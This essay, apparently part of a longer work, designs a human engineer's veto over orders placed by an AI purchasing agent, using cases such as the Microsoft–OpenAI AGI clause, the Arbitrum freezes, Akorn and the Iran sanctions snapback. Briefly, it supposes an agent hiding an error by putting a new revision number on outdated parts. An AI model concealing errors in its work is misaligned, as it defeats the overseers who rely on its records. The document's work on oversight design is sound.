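On the eighteenth day of the veto window, the engineer cancels the parts order because she has found that the purchasing agent ordered from revision C of a drawing after the factory had moved to revision D. Nobody has bribed or threatened her, and her key works. The supplier replies that she misread the log and the agent used D. It adds that even if the agent used C, the revisions differ only in the colour of a coating, so nobody sensible would call C outdated. And she missed a weekly report, so her veto had already passed to the next engineer.

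The supplier is disputing the facts, the meaning of the condition, and who decides whether it was met. Good records can show which drawing the agent used, but what "outdated" means depends on how the firms wrote the condition. If the firms disagree about who decides, each can look for somebody who agrees with it.

### Precise rules and broad standards

The firms could write the condition as a rule that lets the engineer cancel if the order uses anything but the latest revision of a drawing. Or they could write it as a standard that lets her cancel if the order would seriously harm the principal.

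Anyone can apply the rule in minutes, but it is easy to exploit. If prices fall, the principal can issue revision E, which corrects a spelling mistake, and a sound order then meets the condition for a veto. An agent hiding an error can put the newest revision number on parts with the old dimensions, so that a faulty order doesn't meet the condition. The rule also misses faults nobody anticipated, such as an order that follows a correct drawing but is for a machine the factory has sold.

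The standard covers the sold machine, but parties can dispute what counts as serious harm. A principal that wants to escape a commitment will argue that it is serious harm if 2% of the parts fail, or that paying $1.5 million more than the market price is harm.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same question comes up often. A company that buys bolts every day should write a rule. A $10 million custom order is rare and can go wrong in many ways, which favours a standard.

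ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, has a council that can cancel proposals after members have approved them. The ENS documentation lists situations in which the council should act, such as when a proposal is malicious or violates the organisation's constitution, and the list ends with "or similar cases". Anyone can remove the council's power after two years, which limits the damage if it interprets that phrase too broadly.

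For the parts order, the firms can list the faults they expect, such as a superseded drawing or the wrong steel, and let the engineer act on similar faults that would cost the principal more than the $3 million a veto costs the supplier. They should state that a change in market prices is never a fault. They should leave dated copies of the drawings with the lawyer at signing, so that a later revision E doesn't count as a fault.

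### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a contract worth billions of dollars between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a condition that was very hard to apply. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the condition from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019.

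That is a broad standard, and OpenAI, which could gain from meeting it, itself declared that it had. A principal that holds the veto over its own promise is in the same position.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete test the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft from a declaration based on an impressive demonstration, but whether a system could earn $100 billion is a forecast, which is easy to dispute. The test also didn't match the charter's definition. A system that can do most jobs might earn little if competitors sell similar ones cheaply, and a very popular product might earn $100 billion without that ability.

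In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed who decides whether AGI has been reached. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not explain how the companies would choose the panel or how long the panel could take. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would therefore have benefited from a slow panel, but a delay could extend its research rights only until 2030.

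OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read those words as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI had never declared AGI, so nobody had tested the definition or the panel.

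The companies had replaced a condition with a date and a sum of money. This is a good solution whenever it is possible, and the cancellation fee in the parts contract works similarly. But a fee can't replace the condition altogether, because it doesn't help anyone tell a dangerous order from a harmless one.

### The Arbitrum freeze

Arbitrum One is a payment and trading network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its ARB token, known collectively as ArbitrumDAO, govern it by voting and elect a twelve-member Security Council. Users of such networks generally expect that nobody can move their money without their private key. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* makes an exception by letting any nine council members change the network's software immediately, but only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could significantly compromise the network.

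On 18 April 2026 thieves tricked a service run by Kelp DAO, a separate organisation, into releasing tokens worth about $292 million. As Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* recounts, they used the tokens as collateral to borrow real ether, Ethereum's currency, mostly from the lending service Aave. About $71 million of the proceeds ended up on Arbitrum.

On the night of 20 to 21 April, the Arbitrum Security Council took 30,766 ether from the thieves' address without their key. *Security Council Emergency Action* (Arbitrum Security Council, 2026) explains that, in a single transaction, the council replaced one of the network's contracts with a version that could impersonate a sender, used it to send the ether to an address that only a further governance action can open, and restored the original contract.

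It is debatable whether this was an emergency under the constitution. Arbitrum's software had no fault, and the theft had happened elsewhere. But the words "such as" allow for other kinds of emergency, and the thieves could have moved the ether at any moment. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* of 24 May is a much clearer case, because the council repaired a vulnerability in one of Arbitrum's own governance contracts.

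Members who commented on the April freeze mostly approved of it, but several asked what criteria the council had used. One asked whether the authorities have to request a freeze. Another complained that without published criteria, nothing stopped the council from using the power in less clear cases. A defender replied that the power was narrow, because releasing the ether still required a vote. But a vote on releasing this ether doesn't limit whose money the council can freeze next.

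Travers Smith quotes a council member who described "countless hours of debates" and input from law enforcement, so the council took the question seriously. The law firm also warns that someone could trace stolen money to the wrong address, and the council would then take it from an innocent person.

The constitution requires the council to publish a report justifying each emergency action, and token holders can reduce the council's powers or vote members out. But the constitution doesn't name anyone who can rule on whether a particular emergency was real.

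### The creditors' claim

The council could freeze the ether in one transaction, but the vote to release it would normally take at least 42 days. On 25 April, *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues, 2026) proposed giving the ether to a recovery effort for the victims.

On 1 May, before the preliminary vote had finished, lawyers for another group of victims served a restraining notice on ArbitrumDAO. Their clients had won American judgments against North Korea, some more than a decade old, that totalled about $877 million before interest. The clients include relatives of a murdered minister, according to DL News' *Aave secures emergency hearing to void ‘catastrophic’ restraining order*. The lawyers argued that the ether was North Korean property because North Korean hackers had stolen it, so their clients could claim it.

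A court had authorised the lawyers to serve the notice, but the lawyers had signed it, not a judge. It banned any transfer for up to a year, and breaking the ban could be contempt of court.

The freeze had made this claim much easier to pursue. While the ether was at the thieves' address, a court order would have achieved little, since only the thieves had the key. Once the council had shown that it could move the ether, the claimant had someone to serve with a court order. Travers Smith describes an earlier case in which the English High Court ordered a software company to use a flaw in its own program to recover stolen assets. A veto holder should likewise expect that anyone with a claim on an order may ask a court to tell her how to use her veto.

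This dispute also involved facts, meaning and authority. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reports that Aave LLC, an American company that works on the lending service, argued that the link to North Korea was unproven. It also argued that a thief doesn't own what he steals, so North Korea would have no interest in the ether even if its hackers had taken it. The token holders had thought the decision was theirs. In the preliminary vote, 90.96% supported the release and about 9% abstained, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). At least one delegate abstained because of the legal risk.

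Aave LLC asked the court on 4 May to cancel the notice, and Judge Margaret Garnett issued an order on 8 May. Under the order, as yyctrader reports in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, the token holders could vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and nobody who took part would violate the notice. But the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not spend it. Garnett did not decide whether the creditors could claim the money, or whether they had to put up the $300 million cash bond that Aave LLC wanted in case they were wrong.

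The proposal's authors amended it to match the order, and the Arbitrum Foundation opened the binding vote. The May order settled who could hold the ether and left its ownership to be decided later. Garnett also asked whether the law could treat the ether as held in trust for the victims, and whether anyone could identify them and divide it in proportion to their losses. Blockchain News gives 22 May as the deadline for written arguments and 5 June as the next hearing. The hearing date was 45 days after the freeze, so even a fast court would have been too slow for a 30-day veto window.

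Dividing the problem this way is sensible. In the parts contract, someone can decide within days whether the order is cancelled, while the disputed money stays in escrow until a slower decision is made about who owes what.

The council used the same method on 30 October to freeze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB after a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Binance asked for the assets back, and token holders had until 4 December to vote on the request. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* describes terms that address several of the problems from the spring. Nobody may deliver the assets while a court order forbids it, and Binance must give them up if a court finds that they belong to someone else. These terms mattered immediately because a court in Abu Dhabi had issued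 an injunction on 18 November naming the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets.

Binance would also cover the council members' legal costs and liabilities without a cap, except for fraud or wilful misconduct. Delegates had asked for such protection in May, and it is reasonable for volunteers and officials not to risk their savings. But Binance would also receive the assets. If council members come to expect that whoever benefits from a freeze will pay their costs, they have less reason to hesitate. The parts contract avoids this by having both firms pay the engineer's legal costs.

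### A broad standard in court

Merger agreements have long given buyers a broad right to withdraw, usually if the target suffers a "material adverse effect" before the sale closes. In April 2017 the German healthcare group Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion on such terms. Akorn's operating earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) then fell by 55% in a year. Anonymous letters also prompted Fresenius to investigate, and it found serious flaws in the data Akorn used to satisfy drug regulators. Fresenius withdrew in April 2018, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase.

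In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Fresenius, the buyer. No Delaware court had released a buyer on this ground before, although lawyers had been putting the clause into agreements for decades.

Earlier judges had held that an adverse effect must be lasting, measured in years rather than months. Laster found that Akorn's decline had already lasted a year and showed no sign of ending. The agreement made Fresenius bear most risks that affected the whole industry, but Laster found that the decline came largely from new competitors to Akorn's own main products. He put the cost of the regulatory problems at about $900 million, roughly a fifth of the company's value, and considered that material, but he warned against treating a fifth as a fixed threshold. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result that December.

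Akorn argued that Fresenius simply regretted the deal. Perhaps it did, but Laster found that it had valid grounds to end it. The parts contract should treat motives the same way. If the drawing is wrong, the veto is valid even if the principal is delighted to get out of the purchase because prices have fallen. The fall in prices is only a reason to check the drawing more carefully.

*Akorn* is encouraging for those who favor standards, because a judge was able to apply a vague phrase and reach a reasoned decision. But even on a fast track, the case took 162 days from Fresenius's withdrawal to the judgment, with a five-day trial and an opinion of more than 200 pages. The exclusion for industry-wide risks is easier to copy, and the clause about market prices serves the same purpose in the parts contract.

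### Restoring sanctions on Iran

When Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, the UN Security Council used Resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions but kept a way to restore them. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it *believed* to be significant non-performance by another. If the Council did not adopt a resolution continuing the relief within thirty days, the sanctions returned.

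Under this design, nobody has to prove a violation, because a state only has to believe that one occurred. Iran's friends on the Council also can't block the sanctions, because the Council votes on whether to continue the relief. Any permanent member can veto that, and the sanctions return unless the Council votes to continue the relief.

Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025. The basic facts were barely in dispute. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, and Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%. On 19 September the Council voted nine to four against continuing the sanctions relief, with two abstentions. A proposal by China and Russia to delay the decision by six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

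Iran, China and Russia then called the restoration of sanctions void, arguing that the three European states had broken their promises under the deal and had not properly followed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in 2020. No court was responsible for settling the dispute, so governments disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force.

The United States had faced the same objection in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It sent a notification and argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and most governments treated the notification as having no effect.

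So if a trigger is almost impossible to dispute on the facts, any dispute will be about who may use it. The parts contract should state exactly how an engineer loses the veto. The lawyer should keep a record of who holds it on each day, and that record should be final. In the opening example, the engineer would not lose her veto by missing one report, because under the earlier terms the lawyer must first remind her and wait three days. A late payment or other breach by the principal should not affect her veto either, because the supplier would then look for a breach to escape the veto.

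### How sure the engineer can be

Even when the parties agree on the condition and on who judges whether it was met, the evidence can be misleading. In the earlier arithmetic, the engineer made no honest mistakes. Suppose instead that her check catches 90% of harmful orders but also wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

Out of 1,000 orders, 50 are harmful, and she flags 45 of them. The other 950 are sound, and she flags 5% of those, or about 48. So she flags about 93 orders in all, and only 49% of them are harmful. That share is low, even though her check looks quite accurate, because sound orders are so much more common than harmful ones.

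A second engineer can repeat the check independently. If both must flag an order, they catch 81% of the harmful ones (90% of 90%) but wrongly flag only 0.25% of the sound ones (5% of 5%). An order that both flag is harmful 94% of the time. The last column assumes, as before, that a correct veto leaves the two firms $5 million better off and a wrongful one leaves them $3 million worse off.

| What it takes to cancel | Harmful orders caught | Sound orders cancelled, per 1,000 orders | Chance that a cancelled order was harmful | Average gain to both firms, per order |
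|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 48 | 49% | $82,500 |
| Two checks that agree | 81% | 2 | 94% | $195,400 |
| Either of two checks | 99% | 93 | 35% | −$30,400 |

Cancelling an order only when both engineers are worried more than doubles the gain, although it misses more harmful orders. Cancelling whenever either is worried is worse than having no veto. Only orders that fail the first check need the second, so at $50,000 per check, the figure used earlier for an outside recheck, the second adds just $4,600 or so to the average order.

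This depends on the two checks being independent. Suppose half of the first engineer's false alarms come from misfiled drawings, and the second engineer uses the same file. She would then repeat those mistakes, and the chance that a cancelled order was harmful would fall from 94% to about 62%. She should get her own set of drawings from the factory. Two copies of the same AI model are also a poor choice for the two checks, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

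The figures also change as agents improve. If only 1% of orders are harmful, 15% of orders that fail one check are harmful, as are 77% of those that fail both. With a better agent, a larger share of the engineer's vetoes will be mistakes, even if she is as careful as before.

### Burden of proof and the cost of mistakes

In a civil lawsuit, the side with the burden of proof usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. An order that has failed one check has a 49% chance of being harmful, so the case for vetoing it would fall just short of that standard. The two firms would still do better to cancel it, because letting a harmful order stand costs $8 million and any veto costs $3 million, which makes cancelling worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 37.5%.

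With a second check, the exact standard of proof hardly matters. An order that fails the first check but passes the second is harmful only 9% of the time, while one that fails both is harmful 94% of the time, so any standard between those figures leads to the same decision. Getting better evidence is therefore more useful than arguing about the standard.

In *Akorn*, the court put the burden of proof on the buyer who wanted to leave the deal, and the parts contract can likewise require the engineer to show the fault. But the principal has the stock records and the supplier has the machining files. If either firm withholds a record, the engineer should assume that it would have supported the other side.

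The second engineer, who already reviews each veto within three days, can run the second check and reverse the veto if she finds no fault. If she doesn't answer, the veto stands under the earlier terms. That default is also right in this case, since 49% is above 37.5%.

During those three days the supplier should stop spending on the order. A longer suspension costs money, and the cost may fall on people outside the dispute. While the ether on Arbitrum was frozen, Aave's borrowers still owed interest.

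After the review, the order is either cancelled or confirmed permanently. A court can still decide later that the veto was wrongful, but it should award only money. By then the supplier will have scrapped its tooling and the principal will have bought its parts elsewhere, so reviving the order would help neither.

Someone has to pay when a veto is an honest mistake. New York law makes creditors who restrain named property liable to its true owner for the damage, which gives them a reason to be careful. Making the engineer liable in this way would be unwise, because an engineer who might owe $3 million for a false alarm will stay silent. The principal is a better choice, since the veto exists to protect it. It already owes the supplier a $1 million fee after any veto, so it would owe another $2 million after a wrongful one. This would add about $4,750 to the cost of the average order with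 two independent checks, or $95,000 with one.

| Question | Answer that favours the supplier | Answer that favours the principal | Suggestion for the parts order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case? | The engineer must prove the fault | The supplier must prove that the order is sound | The engineer shows the fault, and withheld records count against whoever withholds them |
| What happens during the review? | Work continues at the principal's expense | Work stops at the supplier's expense | Work stops for three days |
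| What if the reviewer is late? | The order stands | The veto stands | The veto stands |
| Can anyone appeal? | A court can revive the order | The veto is final | A court can award money only |
| Who pays for a wrongful veto? | The principal pays the full loss | The supplier bears it | The principal pays the full loss |

The supplier could abuse the promise of compensation by suing after every veto. But if 94% of vetoes are correct, a supplier with no particular evidence has roughly a 6% chance of winning $2 million, so its expected award is about $110,000. Making the loser pay both sides' legal costs should be enough to discourage such suits.

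### Winning by delay

If an order becomes binding when the veto holder stays silent, the supplier can secure it just by prolonging the argument over whether the conditions for a veto were met until the deadline passes, even if it would have lost that argument.

Suppose the engineer asks for the machining file on day 8. On day 12 the supplier asks which version she means. On day 17 it raises a confidentiality concern, on day 25 it sends 4,000 pages, and on day 28 it questions whether she was properly appointed. Each step looks reasonable and nobody has lied, but the order becomes binding on day 30.

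If this leaves her with only ten useful days, she catches 40% of harmful orders instead of 80%, based on the earlier figures for the length of the window. The delay prevents a veto on 2% of all orders, and each avoided veto is worth $2 million to the supplier even after the cancellation fee. So a supplier that doesn't know whether its order is harmful would still gain an average of $40,000 from being slow, which is much more than the letters cost.

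A firm deadline for objections helps most with questions of authority. Either firm can challenge an engineer's appointment within three days of learning of it, and after that it loses the right to do so. (If the appointment has to stay secret, the lawyer can hear objections to everyone on the list before drawing a name.)

The veto window should pause while the engineer waits for a record she has requested to establish the facts, within the ten-day limit on pauses that already applies to threats and lost keys. When the ten days run out, she decides from the records she has. The same rule should apply to the principal, because it can withhold its own demand forecast while it watches prices fall. If the forecast doesn't arrive, she should assume it would have shown the order to be sound.

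Once she has filed a veto, arguing about it can't run out the clock, because it already counts from the day she files it.

The states that restored sanctions on Iran also faced a fixed end date. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the procedure took thirty days, so a notification sent after 18 September would have come too late. The Europeans sent theirs three weeks before that deadline. They also offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks and let inspectors back in, but they made the offer when the countdown was already close, so Iran could not gain just by prolonging the negotiations. Filing early protects the engineer against delay in the same way that it protects against threats.

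## Testing the whole arrangement before relying on it

Each protection so far deals with one kind of failure, but the parts order needs all of them to work. The table gives each failure a rough probability. Some come from the earlier arithmetic, such as the 5% of sound orders that the engineer's check wrongly flags. Others are guesses, which the firms should replace with their own.

| Cause | Chance that it stops a needed veto | Chance that it voids a sound order |
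|---|---|---|
| Bribery by the supplier | 10% | None |
| Threats | 5% | 2% |
| Collusion with the agent's side | 5% | 4% |
| Lost or misused keys, or a closed institution | 1% | 0.1% |
| A mistake about the condition | 10% | 5% |

A needed veto goes through only if none of the five causes stops it. If the causes are independent, the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 72.4%, so 27.6% of needed vetoes are missed. By the same calculation, 10.7% of sound orders are voided. Since 5% of orders are harmful, the chance that an order is voided is 0.05 × 72.4% + 0.95 × 10.7%, or 13.8%.

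The firms can also require both independent checks described earlier to show that the condition was met. This changes only the last row of the table, to 19% and 0.25%.

| | One check | Two checks that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Needed vetoes missed | 27.6% | 34.9% |
| Expected harm that remains, out of $0.4 million | $0.11 million | $0.14 million |
| Sound orders voided | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| All orders voided | 13.8% | 9.2% |
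| Supplier's expected profit, before any cancellation fee | $0.59 million | $0.72 million |

The supplier would accept either version, since both are far below its limit of one third. But it would earn $1 million if there were no veto. With one check, the veto costs the supplier $0.41 million and saves the principal only $0.29 million. With two checks the costs and savings nearly match, though the veto still falls about $15,000 short of paying for itself, without counting the engineer's fee. (This ignores anything the principal saves by buying cheaper parts elsewhere.)

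The second check can't do more because most of the remaining wrongful vetoes come from collusion and threats. Careful checking doesn't stop an engineer who has agreed to lie. Halving the 4% chance of collusion would be worth about $56,000 per order, and the veto would then pay for itself. Halving the 10% chance of bribery would be worth only about $9,000, because bribery affects the one order in twenty that is harmful, while collusion of this kind affects the other nineteen. A firm with these odds should next spend money on the cancellation fee that follows the market price.

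### When one person causes two failures

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the causes are independent, although it has little effect on the total. Even if no two causes ever coincided, the share of missed vetoes would be 31% instead of 27.6%. The assumption becomes a problem when someone relies on one safeguard to catch the failure of another.

For example, a Defense Department official had to visit the White House every thirty days to look at the American president's nuclear launch codes. In *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?*, General Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time, says the codes disappeared around 2000 and nobody noticed for months. Each time the official came, an aide explained that the president had the codes but was in a meeting. The loss came to light only when the whole set was due for replacement. CBS News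 notes that another officer dates a loss of the codes to 1998, and it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same incident.

The aide was responsible for the codes and also answered the questions about them. Suppose an engineer has a 5% chance of losing her key, and a monthly check misses one lost key in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected loss is 0.5%. If the check is just asking the engineer, and she is too embarrassed to admit the loss, the chance stays at 5%. Shelton writes that checkers must now wait until they see the codes, with no exceptions.

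In the parts contract, the lawyer is the person to worry about. The earlier precautions had the lawyer draw the engineer's name, pass on her questions, receive her weekly reports, decide whether she is under duress and choose which orders an outside firm rechecks. Each job made sense by itself, but together they let a supplier who bribes the lawyer learn who the engineer is, move the veto to someone else and make sure that nobody rechecks the order. The firms should split these jobs between two people in different practices. At the least, they should give the draw and the choice of rechecks to someone who never learns what the engineer has reported.

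A supplier can also switch methods. Suppose better protection cuts the chance of successful bribery from 10% to 2%. With one check and everything else unchanged, missed vetoes would drop from 27.6% to 21.2%. But if the supplier turns to threats instead, and their chance of success rises from 5% to 12%, missed vetoes would drop only to 27.0%.

Holders who meet in one place can all fail at once. Notes from a call of the Security Council of Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, advise members against gathering this way because someone could force them all to sign (OPSC's *Update on Protocol Upgrades*).

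### Timed drills

Several blockchain councils publish the results of their drills. ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum, has a twelve-member council that can freeze it in an emergency. ZK Nation's *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run* describes a rehearsal on 2 December 2024, on a copy of the network used for testing. The council needed three signatures within three hours of the alarm and had five after 25 minutes. The drill also showed, probably more usefully, that the web application for signing had trouble displaying signatures and that the alarm depended too much on single points of failure.

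In January 2026, the eight members of ENS's council received empty transactions to sign. Four members, enough to act, signed one within two hours, and all eight signed a second in under two days, according to ENS's *Security Council* (2026).

But signers have nothing to decide about an empty transaction, and in real cases deciding can take much longer than signing. The Arbitrum Security Council completed one emergency repair in about two hours in October 2025. It completed another in May 2026 about 66 hours after the first notice. L2BEAT's *security councils in practice* describes a council whose technically skilled members check proposals with their own tools. This makes it hard to trick them into signing something malicious, but their actions take at least 24 hours on average, which may be too slow in an emergency.

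A useful drill for an engineer with a thirty-day window would measure how many days pass between the order and her report, including the wait for records from both firms. If she usually reports on day 26, her report comes too late for the outside recheck, which needs it by day 20.

The person who holds the power should take part in the drill. On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter became the first American president to join a simulated nuclear attack, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Defence officials had been rehearsing without a president since May. Carter had never met most of the more than twenty people on the call, and he asked how he could take their advice. He also found the handbook of options too complicated. Its designers, who had spent years guessing what a president would want to see, simplified it afterwards, and the White House asked for fewer people on future calls.

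The military also told participants to destroy any recordings of that exercise. The need for secrecy may have justified this for a nuclear war exercise, but the two firms should keep a record of every drill so they can tell whether the second went better than the first.

Drills also have to be repeated, because procedures decay when nobody uses them. When Carter's staff took over the White House's emergency procedures in 1977, they found them "neglected, rusty, and out of date", according to *Memorandum From Crisis Management Staff* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977).

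### Trial vetoes and proof of the key

A trial veto tests the whole arrangement. The firms can set up a dummy order with $100 in escrow and have the engineer cancel it. Both firms should receive the alert, the supplier should stop work for three days, the second engineer should review the veto, and the $100 should come back. Then they can repeat the trial with something broken, such as a first engineer who doesn't answer or a supplier who sends its records late. In one of the American nuclear exercises, the planners destroyed the simulated command and intelligence centres, and a former official recalled that "the exercise ground to a halt". That was an unpleasant result, but it was better to discover the problem in an exercise than in a real attack.

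Drills can also get people used to signing without checking, because the test messages are harmless. The thieves who robbed Drift relied on people approving things they hadn't understood. ENS reminded its members to check what they were signing. The engineer's test signatures should name the dummy order and expire as quickly as her real ones.

The firms can test the engineer's judgement by taking old orders, replacing the drawing in some of them with a superseded version, and asking her to find the problems. If she catches 18 of 20 planted faults, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The test may also overstate how well she does in real work, because planted faults are likely to be simpler than real ones and she knows that somebody is watching.

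It takes less effort for the engineer to prove regularly that she still has her key. Optimism requires each member of its council to prove control of their key about every three months by using it on the blockchain, according to Optimism's *Security Council*. Signing an upgrade counts as proof, and Optimism's *Security Council Season 7 Retrospective* reports that nobody needed a separate check that season. Three months is too long for a thirty-day veto, because she could lose her key and the thirty days could run out between two checks. The engineer can instead sign her weekly report with the key she would use to cancel the order, since signing with a different key would not prove that she can still veto.

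### Staged bribe offers

Offering an engineer a bribe is the most direct way to find out whether she takes them. Moldova tested its public officials this way, and one case reached the European Court of Human Rights.

Ivan Cavca ran a local office of Moldova's environmental inspectorate. In May 2019 he caught a man cutting down a tree illegally. The man, an undercover tester, offered him brandy, fish, money and the chainsaw. Cavca refused and reported the offence. When the tester later came to his office, Cavca explained that a forester had been present the first time. He then accepted the chainsaw and pointed out a car to put it in. He lost his job. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *ECtHR Differentiates between Provocations and Integrity Testing* (2025) reports that the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to a fair trial, because the Moldovan courts had not properly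 considered his claim that the tester provoked him.

The court also held that such a test is not entrapment in itself. It accepted testing officials who were not individually under suspicion, provided that the authorities had identified a risk of corruption in the organisation, a judge authorised and supervised the test, the penalty was only disciplinary, and the official could contest the result. It did not decide how far a tester may go. Verfassungsblog's *It's Not a Trap* (2025) suggests ruling out excessive offers and emotional blackmail.

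The same article reports that the number of Moldovan officials who reported bribe offers rose from almost zero to several dozen when testing began in 2014, then fell back to almost zero after the constitutional court curtailed the tests. Its author, Tilman Hoppe, favours the method and had advised Moldova's anti-corruption agency on it, but one would expect this pattern if officials feared that any offer might be a test. The number of reports is still a poor measure of honesty. Moldovan police reported 86 attempted bribes in 2022 and 494 in 2025, according to Moldpres' *Around 500 attempts to bribe reported by police officers* (2026). The interior minister credits the officers' integrity, but people may also have offered more bribes.

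Tests lose value when people recognise them. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) found that New York's random tests of police officers had become so routine that officers might spot them, and that testers often failed to record what happened. The police department replied that even a recognisable test deters misconduct. That may be true of misconduct that resembles the test, but an officer who can spot the tests can tell which offers are real.

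Under the supply contract, the engineer earns $2 million for proving a bribe offer. She can't earn that for reporting an offer staged as a test, so the contract should pay her a small fixed sum for that instead. The smaller payment doesn't weaken the deterrent. Suppose half of all offers are staged, she can't tell which, and accepting a staged one costs her $0.5 million in lost work. A real briber then has to pay her $0.5 million more to make up for the risk that the offer is a test.

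Staged offers are fair to the engineer only under certain terms. She should agree in her contract that she may be tested. Moldovan law required officials to sign a notice that they could be tested, and in 2016 the country's supreme court reinstated a man who had never received one. The offer should be of a realistic size, and the tester should make it once, record it and accept a refusal. If she fails, she should get a hearing before she is removed from the list, and she should keep her licence and her bond. *Integrity Testing* (Hoppe, 2014) makes a similar point about public officials, who face neither fines nor prison for failing. Even a pretended bribe may be illegal in some countries, so the firms need legal advice before they try this.

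An outside tester, rather than either firm, should run the tests and deposit a sealed description of each staged offer beforehand. Otherwise, a supplier caught offering a real bribe can claim it was a test. The tester is also worth bribing. Verfassungsblog quotes a warning that corrupt officials would pay well to know the targets and timing of tests.

All this is probably excessive for a single parts order, but it makes more sense for an institute that supplies engineers to many firms. Even then, a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. If one engineer in ten would take a bribe, there is still a 12% chance that twenty randomly chosen engineers all refuse.

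### Past decisions and years without a veto

The firms can also have someone re-examine old decisions. New York's Commission to Combat Police Corruption does this with the police department's internal investigations, and reviewed 81 closed cases from 2022 and 2023. It also attends briefings on ongoing cases. Its director used to choose which cases the investigators presented, but since mid-2023 the investigators have made the final choice, according to its *Twenty-Second Annual Report of the Commission* (2025). A reviewer should choose the sample independently, because people rarely volunteer their worst work.

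The sample also has to include orders the engineer let stand, because any missed vetoes are among them. With the one-check figures, about one such order in 62 was harmful. At $50,000 per recheck, finding one missed veto would cost about $3.1 million on average, so random review suits cheap, frequent purchases better than $10 million orders. For large orders, it is more efficient to wait for a fault to show and then investigate why the engineer missed it.

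Often there will be no veto to review. ENS reported in January 2026 that its council had never needed to intervene. Suppose 5% of orders are harmful and an engineer has let ten in a row stand. An engineer who cancels every harmful order and no others would have this record 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and one who never opens the files would always have it. A principal who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the engineer never opens the files at about 62%, only a little above the 50% they started with. An unbroken record would look suspicious only after about 60 orders, or twenty years at three orders a year, because a perfect engineer would then have one just 5% of the time.

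The same record is more informative for the supplier, who mainly wants to know that *v* is below one third. If *v* were one third, all eight orders would stand only 4% of the time. But this assumes that the past orders resemble the next one. If prices were steady, nobody had a reason to escape an order, and the record doesn't show what the engineer would do when a rival offers the parts for $1.5 million less. The supplier should ask how many of the eight orders stood after a fall in prices, and give most weight to those.

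### Checklist for the principal

- Confirm that the engineer gets drawings and stock records directly from the firms' systems, without the agent's help.
- Watch her sign with the key that would cancel the order, and have her successor do the same.
- Run one trial veto through to the returned money, and another with the engineer missing.
- Give her planted faults to find before you rely on her catch rate.
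- List everyone who checks someone else, and make sure that nobody checks their own work or holds two jobs that should check each other.
- Work out the harm that would remain if a quarter or a third of needed vetoes failed. If you can't afford it, reduce the order or delay the work.
- Add up what the veto costs both firms, including wrongful vetoes, and drop it if a cancellation fee would do the same job.

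### Checklist for the counterparty

- Estimate *v* for a year in which prices fall, and refuse the order if your expected profit is negative.
- Sign the engineer's contract yourself, so that nobody can change her terms or replace her without following the agreed procedure.
- Have the cancellation fee in escrow before you buy tooling.
- Check that the terms exclude price changes as a reason for a veto and fix the drawings on the day of signing.
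- Find the deadline for every step, and what happens if nobody meets it.
- Ask for the results of the drills, and for past orders that stood although the principal could have bought more cheaply elsewhere.
- Rehearse stopping work for three days, and find out what it costs you.
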